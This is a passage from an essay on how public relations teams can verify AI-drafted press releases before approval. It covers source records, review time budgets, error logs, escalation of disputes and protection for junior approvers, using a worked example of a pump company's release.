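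The source record develops a suggestion from Tsipursky (2026), in *AI Guardrails That Protect Trust Without Slowing Communications*. He argues that an organisation should specify who reviews AI output, what that person compares it with and which questions she has to answer before release, rather than just telling employees to check it. The reviewer of a crisis statement, for instance, would compare the draft with the incident log, the legal advice and the latest decision by the organisation's leaders. He also recommends tracking corrections, retractions, complaints and time spent on review, which is most of the information needed for the error log.

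The other two requirements address failures that a code of ethics can't easily prevent. One is a limit on time, because even an honest approver can't trace twenty claims in ten minutes. The other is freezing the text, because Meta's AI could distort the bookshop's advertisement after the photographer had approved it.

The press officer could meet all seven requirements and still check badly. She may open the right page of the accounts and misread it, for example. Her employer would have to test her with planted errors to find out how often this happens, and it could add her results to the evidence of subject knowledge.

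### A press release with 20 claims

Suppose the pump company adopts this standard, and an AI system drafts a press release containing 20 checkable claims about a new pump. A claim is checkable if a document or a person could show it to be false. The 20 would include the claim that the pump uses 15% less electricity than the previous model, but not that it "takes the hard work out of gardening".

| Kind of claim | Number | Minutes each | Total minutes |
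|---|---|---|---|
| Names, dates and specifications in company files | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Sales and energy figures | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| References to outside research | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Quotations | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Comparisons with rival products | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| **All claims** | **20** | | **69** |

The press officer also needs about ten minutes to look for omissions, ten to record her sources and three to compare the final file with the one she approved, which brings the whole check to 92 minutes. These times are estimates, and the company should replace them with its own after timing a few releases. The 12 harder claims take up 61 of the 69 minutes spent checking claims. If every claim were as easy to check as a product name, the whole check could take less than an hour. With only ten minutes, she could confirm the eight easy claims but would have almost no time for the figures, the research or the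 quotations.

At two o'clock, before she reads the draft, she lists what the release should contain, such as the warranty and the safety warning. She asks the chief executive's office to confirm his quotation, and an engineer to check the energy figures and the comparisons with rival pumps. While she waits, she searches for the university study and finds that it doesn't exist. The accounts show that sales rose by 9%, but the draft gives 12%. She deletes the reference to the study, corrects the sales figure and enters both errors in the log.

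At ten to four, the engineer still hasn't been able to confirm that the pump is the quietest in its class. The press officer refuses to approve the release with that claim in it, although her manager wants to keep the claim because the headline depends on it. Under the company's rule, the dispute goes to the head of legal affairs, who can overrule her only by approving the release in his own name. He decides to remove the claim, and she approves the revised text. When a colleague tries to improve the headline at two minutes to four, the software requires a new approval. This takes her three minutes because she needs to check only the new headline.

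A week later, a journalist points out that the release gives the wrong motor power. The company corrects the page, adds the date and the old figure, and emails the forty journalists who received the original. The log now contains two errors that she caught and one that she missed. Her detection rate for this release was at most two in three, since there may be other errors that nobody has noticed. The company can learn very little from one release, but after fifty it might find that most of the errors she misses are in technical specifications, and ask the engineer to check those too.

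If the draft had arrived at three o'clock, the company would have had to delay the release or shorten it. Cutting the comparisons and the references to research would remove five claims and save about 31 minutes. AI systems make it easy to add such claims to a draft, and deleting one is often quicker than checking it.

### Loyalty to the client

Some would object that a press officer should be loyal to her employer, and so should not be able to block its message. The PRSA's code does list advocacy and loyalty among its values, but it also asks members to honour the public interest and to turn down clients who require them to break the code. Keeping the facts accurate still leaves a press officer plenty of room to advocate for her employer. The pump company, for example, can open with its energy savings and leave the price until the last paragraph.

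The harder conflicts concern true statements. In PRNEWS's *Before You Hit Send* (2026), Matthew Marcial, the PRSA's chief executive, observes that ethical problems usually arrive as routine editing requests, such as to soften a statement or leave out an awkward fact. In one of his examples, a communicator is asked to promote good survey results without mentioning the small sample size. A source record won't reveal this problem, because the claim that 80% of customers preferred the new pump passes if the survey found that, even if only ten people took part.

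The standard could require the sample size beside every survey result and the base year beside every percentage change. Rules like these can't cover every misleading omission, so the approver must also be able to refuse a text that would mislead readers, even if every sentence has a source. Her employer will sometimes think she has gone too far, so disputes should go to someone who has to sign the decision in his own name.

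An agency's contract should allow it to withhold a text without paying a penalty. Even then, an agency that gets half its income from one client will find it hard to refuse. The standard can make a refusal visible and protect it formally, but it can't make the agency financially independent.

### Small teams

An agency that issues 50 such releases a year would spend about 77 hours, or roughly two working weeks, checking them. The PRCA accepts that smaller teams face the same ethical expectations as large ones, often without the money for secure tools, training and governance. They may still feel pressure to use AI. In PRSA's *S&T Live Recap* (2026), J.R. Hoeft, a member of PRSA's ethics board, calls it "professional malpractice" for a PR practitioner not to use AI.

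Much of this work isn't new. Before AI existed, somebody should still have confirmed the sales figure, and a writer who took it from the accounts had already done so. With AI, a writer can produce a claim without knowing where it came from, so the reviewer has to find the source. Tsipursky points out that a draft produced in two minutes creates no value if it needs 30 minutes of correction. An agency should write the release from the sources itself if checking an AI draft would take longer.

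Small teams can also check less. They could keep a file of product specifications, job titles and company history, check it every three months and copy from it. They can apply the full standard to anything about money, safety, health or other people, and trace only the main claim in routine text, such as a notice about the office's Christmas opening hours. Lasky and Richman similarly advise agencies to distinguish routine internal uses of AI, such as summarising meeting notes, from uses that contribute materially to work for clients or the public.

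A person who works alone can always refuse to publish, but she has nobody inside the firm to answer to. Her client can hold her accountable by asking for the source record with each release, but must then read it at least occasionally.

### Paperwork without scrutiny

People can fill in a source record without checking anything, just as they can click "approve". The standard makes this riskier because an auditor can check whether an entry such as "page 14, March accounts" is right, which isn't possible with a tick beside "facts checked". Tracing one claim from each release would take the director only a few minutes each time, and the press officer can't know in advance which claim she will choose.

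An empty error log is also informative. Suppose that 5% of AI drafts contain an error and the press officer catches half of the faulty ones. She would then have about a 0.6% chance (0.975²⁰⁰) of finding nothing in 200 drafts. A director who sees an empty log after 200 drafts should suspect that the officer isn't checking or isn't recording what she finds, although the AI system may also be unusually good. An officer can easily pad the log with trivial corrections, so the director should look at what the errors were as well as how many there were.

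The records will still become a formality if nobody has time to read them. An employer that can't spare a few minutes per release to read them would do better to keep fewer records and read those. The two most useful records are the source of each claim and the final approved text, because an outsider can compare both with what the company published.

### Blame for junior staff

A named approver is convenient for a company that wants someone to blame. It could assign the job to a 23-year-old assistant, give her ten minutes to review each release, and dismiss her after the first scandal. She would be in a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she had little chance to prevent.

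Verčič and colleagues write that "ignorance cannot be an excuse for harmful practice". This is reasonable for a senior practitioner who didn't bother to learn what AI gets wrong, but harsh on an assistant whose employer never gave her access to the accounts. It is better to put the burden on organisations, as McCapra does by asking them to make sure their overseers know enough.

The standard protects the assistant mainly by recording the conditions she worked under. If the record shows that she had ten minutes for 20 claims, her manager has to explain why he allowed so little time. If it shows that he overruled her, he counts as the approver and answers for the release. The company should therefore let her record her own time and objections, and keep a copy that her manager can't edit. The approver should also be senior enough for a refusal to be credible, even if a junior colleague traces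 the claims.

Tsipursky warns that punishing every mistake encourages people to hide their mistakes. A press officer who expects a reprimand for each entry in the error log will soon stop making entries, and the company will lose its only evidence of what goes wrong. The company could promise not to discipline staff for honest errors they report, and reserve punishment for inventing source records, hiding errors and repeatedly failing to check when they had time.

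That promise has limits. If an honest error injures a customer, the company may have to remove the approver from her role while it investigates, and the promise won't bind a court. But she would at least have a record of which sources she opened, how long she had and who else approved the text, which she could use in her defence. A press officer who has only clicked "approve" would have no such record.
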